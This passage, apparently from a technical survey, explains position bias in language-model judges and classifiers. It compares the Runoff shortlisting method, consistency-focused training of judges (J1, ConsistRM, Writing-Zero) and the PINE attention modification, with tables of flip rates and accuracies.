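Covering every order soon becomes impractical as lists grow beyond two options. A list of 20 has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible orders. Some developers instead average over rotations of the list, which put every option in every position once, but this covers only 20 of those orders. The result still depends on the starting order.

Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, first examined where the remaining flips occur. They used language models that return probabilities over a list of options, and had each model score every option separately with a yes-or-no question. The separate scores can't depend on the order of the list, so they measure the model's certainty independently.

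Most flips happened among the few options the model ranked highest. With 20 options, at least one of the two conflicting answers was in the model's top three in over 90% of flips. Flips were also more common when the model was uncertain. For Qwen3-8B, the flip rate was over a third when the separate scores gave the top option a probability below 0.8, and 7% when they gave it 0.999 or more. The probabilities from the full list were little help in predicting flips, because the model's average confidence in its answer was at least 93% in every group. The model was uncertain more often with longer lists, which helps explain why its flip rate on banking requests rose from 4.7% with two options to 17.0% with 20.

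Rearranging only the unlikely options, those outside the top three, still changed 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers, about as many as rearranging the top three among themselves (14.0%). This fits Rajput and colleagues' finding that irrelevant options shifted Jev's odds, and it is a reason to remove such options before the comparison.

The researchers' method, Runoff, first scores every option separately and keeps the smallest group of top options that together hold at least 99% of the probability, with a minimum of three. It then lists only those options, ordered by score, and averages the model's log-probabilities over every rotation of the list. The model receives the same requests regardless of the options' original order, so any remaining flips must come from the model giving different outputs for identical requests.

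If the original list has $K$ options and the short list has $m$, the model processes $K + m^2$ options in total, whereas rotating the full list requires $K^2$. With 20 options and a short list of four, that is 36 instead of 400. The table shows each method's results on topic and banking classification, averaged over two open models.

| Options | Flips, one pass | Flips, all rotations | Flips, Runoff | Accuracy, one pass | Accuracy, all rotations | Accuracy, Runoff |
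|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 95.8% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| 8 | 8.5% | 3.8% | 0% | 84.4% | 84.3% | 84.2% |
| 20 | 14.4% | 8.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 74.5% | 73.8% |

Runoff removed every flip but barely changed accuracy. Across five datasets, including exam questions, the two open models averaged about 69% with Runoff, 68% with one pass and 70% with full rotations. Runoff did worse than full rotations mainly on reasoning questions, where the short list more often left out the correct answer. Choosing by the separate scores alone also removed every flip, but accuracy was only 63.3%. The comparison step therefore adds useful information, as it did for the ordinary pairs in Jeong and colleagues' experiment.

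On commercial models, Runoff cut Jev's average flip rate from 5.3% to 0.9% and raised its accuracy by 0.9 points. It cut GPT-6 Luna's average flip rate from 13.2% to zero and raised its accuracy by 1.6 points. Jev's remaining flips occurred because it can return different probabilities for identical requests.

Most of these tests used classification or exam questions, so the results may not carry over to judging long responses. Runoff is of little use when a judge compares only two responses, because the short list would include both and the method would reduce to averaging over the two orders after two unnecessary calls.

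### Training judges to agree with themselves

Training can make a judge more consistent without extra calls during use. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models to reason before comparing two responses. They used 22,000 synthetic pairs in which the better response was known. In one version of the training, the model earned a reward only if it chose correctly in both orders. Rewarding agreement alone would also have rewarded consistently wrong choices.

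To see why the joint reward discourages position bias, suppose a model is right with probability $a_1$ when the better response comes first and $a_2$ when it comes second. If its two verdicts are independent, the expected joint reward is $a_1 a_2$. A model with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 has an average accuracy of 60% and an expected reward of 0.27. A model with a probability of 0.6 in both orders has the same average accuracy but an expected reward of 0.36.

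The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter models on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of about 12,700 pairs with verifiable answers. The last column gives the average accuracy across the two orders. For the model that scores each response separately, the flip column shows ties, and the last column counts each tie as half correct.

| Training | Right in both orders | Flips or ties | Average accuracy |
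|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 8B) | 30.2% | 44.1% | 54.4% |
| One random order per pair | 38.3% | 36.7% | 58.0% |
| Both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 58.8% |
| Both orders, joint reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 58.3% |
| Separate scores | 53.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% |

Showing the model both orders during training barely changed its flip rate on this benchmark. The joint reward lowered the flip rate by 8 points but did not improve average accuracy. The share of pairs the model got wrong in both orders rose by 3 to 6 points, depending on which of the paper's columns one uses, because the columns don't quite add up. Nearly equal numbers of flips became consistent right answers and consistent wrong answers.

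Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the separate-scoring model outperforms the pairwise ones because it is right in both orders more often. The 8B models had about the same average accuracy on this benchmark. On JudgeBench, which has only 350 pairs, separate scoring did better at 8B and slightly worse at 70B.

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model to agree with its own verdicts. The model judged each pair eight times, and the average verdict was combined with the labels the method had generated for that pair in earlier rounds to form a new label. Verdicts that matched the new label earned a reward, with a small bonus for written critiques that resembled the others. The researchers used human labels to choose the training data, removing every pair that the original model judged correctly all eight times, although the paper describes the method as free of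 human annotation.

This reward does not compare the two orders, so if a model always picks the first response on some pair, all eight verdicts agree and the training reinforces the bias. Even so, the training mostly improved Qwen3-4B's consistency, as it did with J1. On RewardBench, the share of pairs it got right in both orders rose from 69.7% to 74.2%, while accuracy in a single order rose only from 78.6% to 80.3%. If accuracy in the reverse order was similar, the flip rate fell from about 18% to 12%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on human labels gave almost the same single-order accuracy, 80.0%, but left a flip rate of about 17%.

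In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) tracked position bias while training a pairwise reward model for creative writing in Chinese. They began with reasoning examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave the first response the higher score about 60% of the time. To remove this bias from their data, they kept only pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders. The model trained on these balanced examples still tended to favour the second response.

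Reinforcement learning on pairs in both orders then moved the share of verdicts for the first response towards 50%. The share still varied from batch to batch, so the researchers weighted the training signal. For example, if 60% of the verdicts in a batch favoured the first response, they multiplied the signal from correct verdicts for the first response by 0.8 and from correct verdicts for the second by 1.2. This visibly reduced the variation.

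A model can pick each position equally often and still reverse its verdicts when the order is swapped, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out. It can also be inaccurate. Jia and colleagues' finished model was right 57.5% and 54.8% of the time on two in-house sets of writing preferences. Taking the majority of eight verdicts raised these figures to 59.2% and 57.6%. The team had stopped training early because their sampling method was discarding over 95% of the prompts, so longer training might have improved the results.

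### Attention that treats every position alike

Because of the causal mask, the model's internal states for the second response can reflect the content of both responses, while those for the first cannot. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) proposes to remove this asymmetry with PINE, a method that changes the attention mask and position encodings so that they affect every document in the input equally. PINE requires no training, but it needs extra computation and access to the model's internals, which developers don't have when they use a closed model through an API.

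Huang and colleagues describe drawbacks of two earlier approaches to reducing order effects. Some methods give all the options the same positions and prevent them from attending to one another. Order then can't matter, but the model also can't compare the options as it reads them, which tends to reduce accuracy. PINE and similar methods reassign the positions instead, but Huang and colleagues report that accuracy still varies with the order.

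A model unaffected by the order of two responses could still prefer the one labelled A, or the longer one. Making a judge ignore the order of turns in a conversation would also remove information it needs, such as whether a correction came before or after the mistake.
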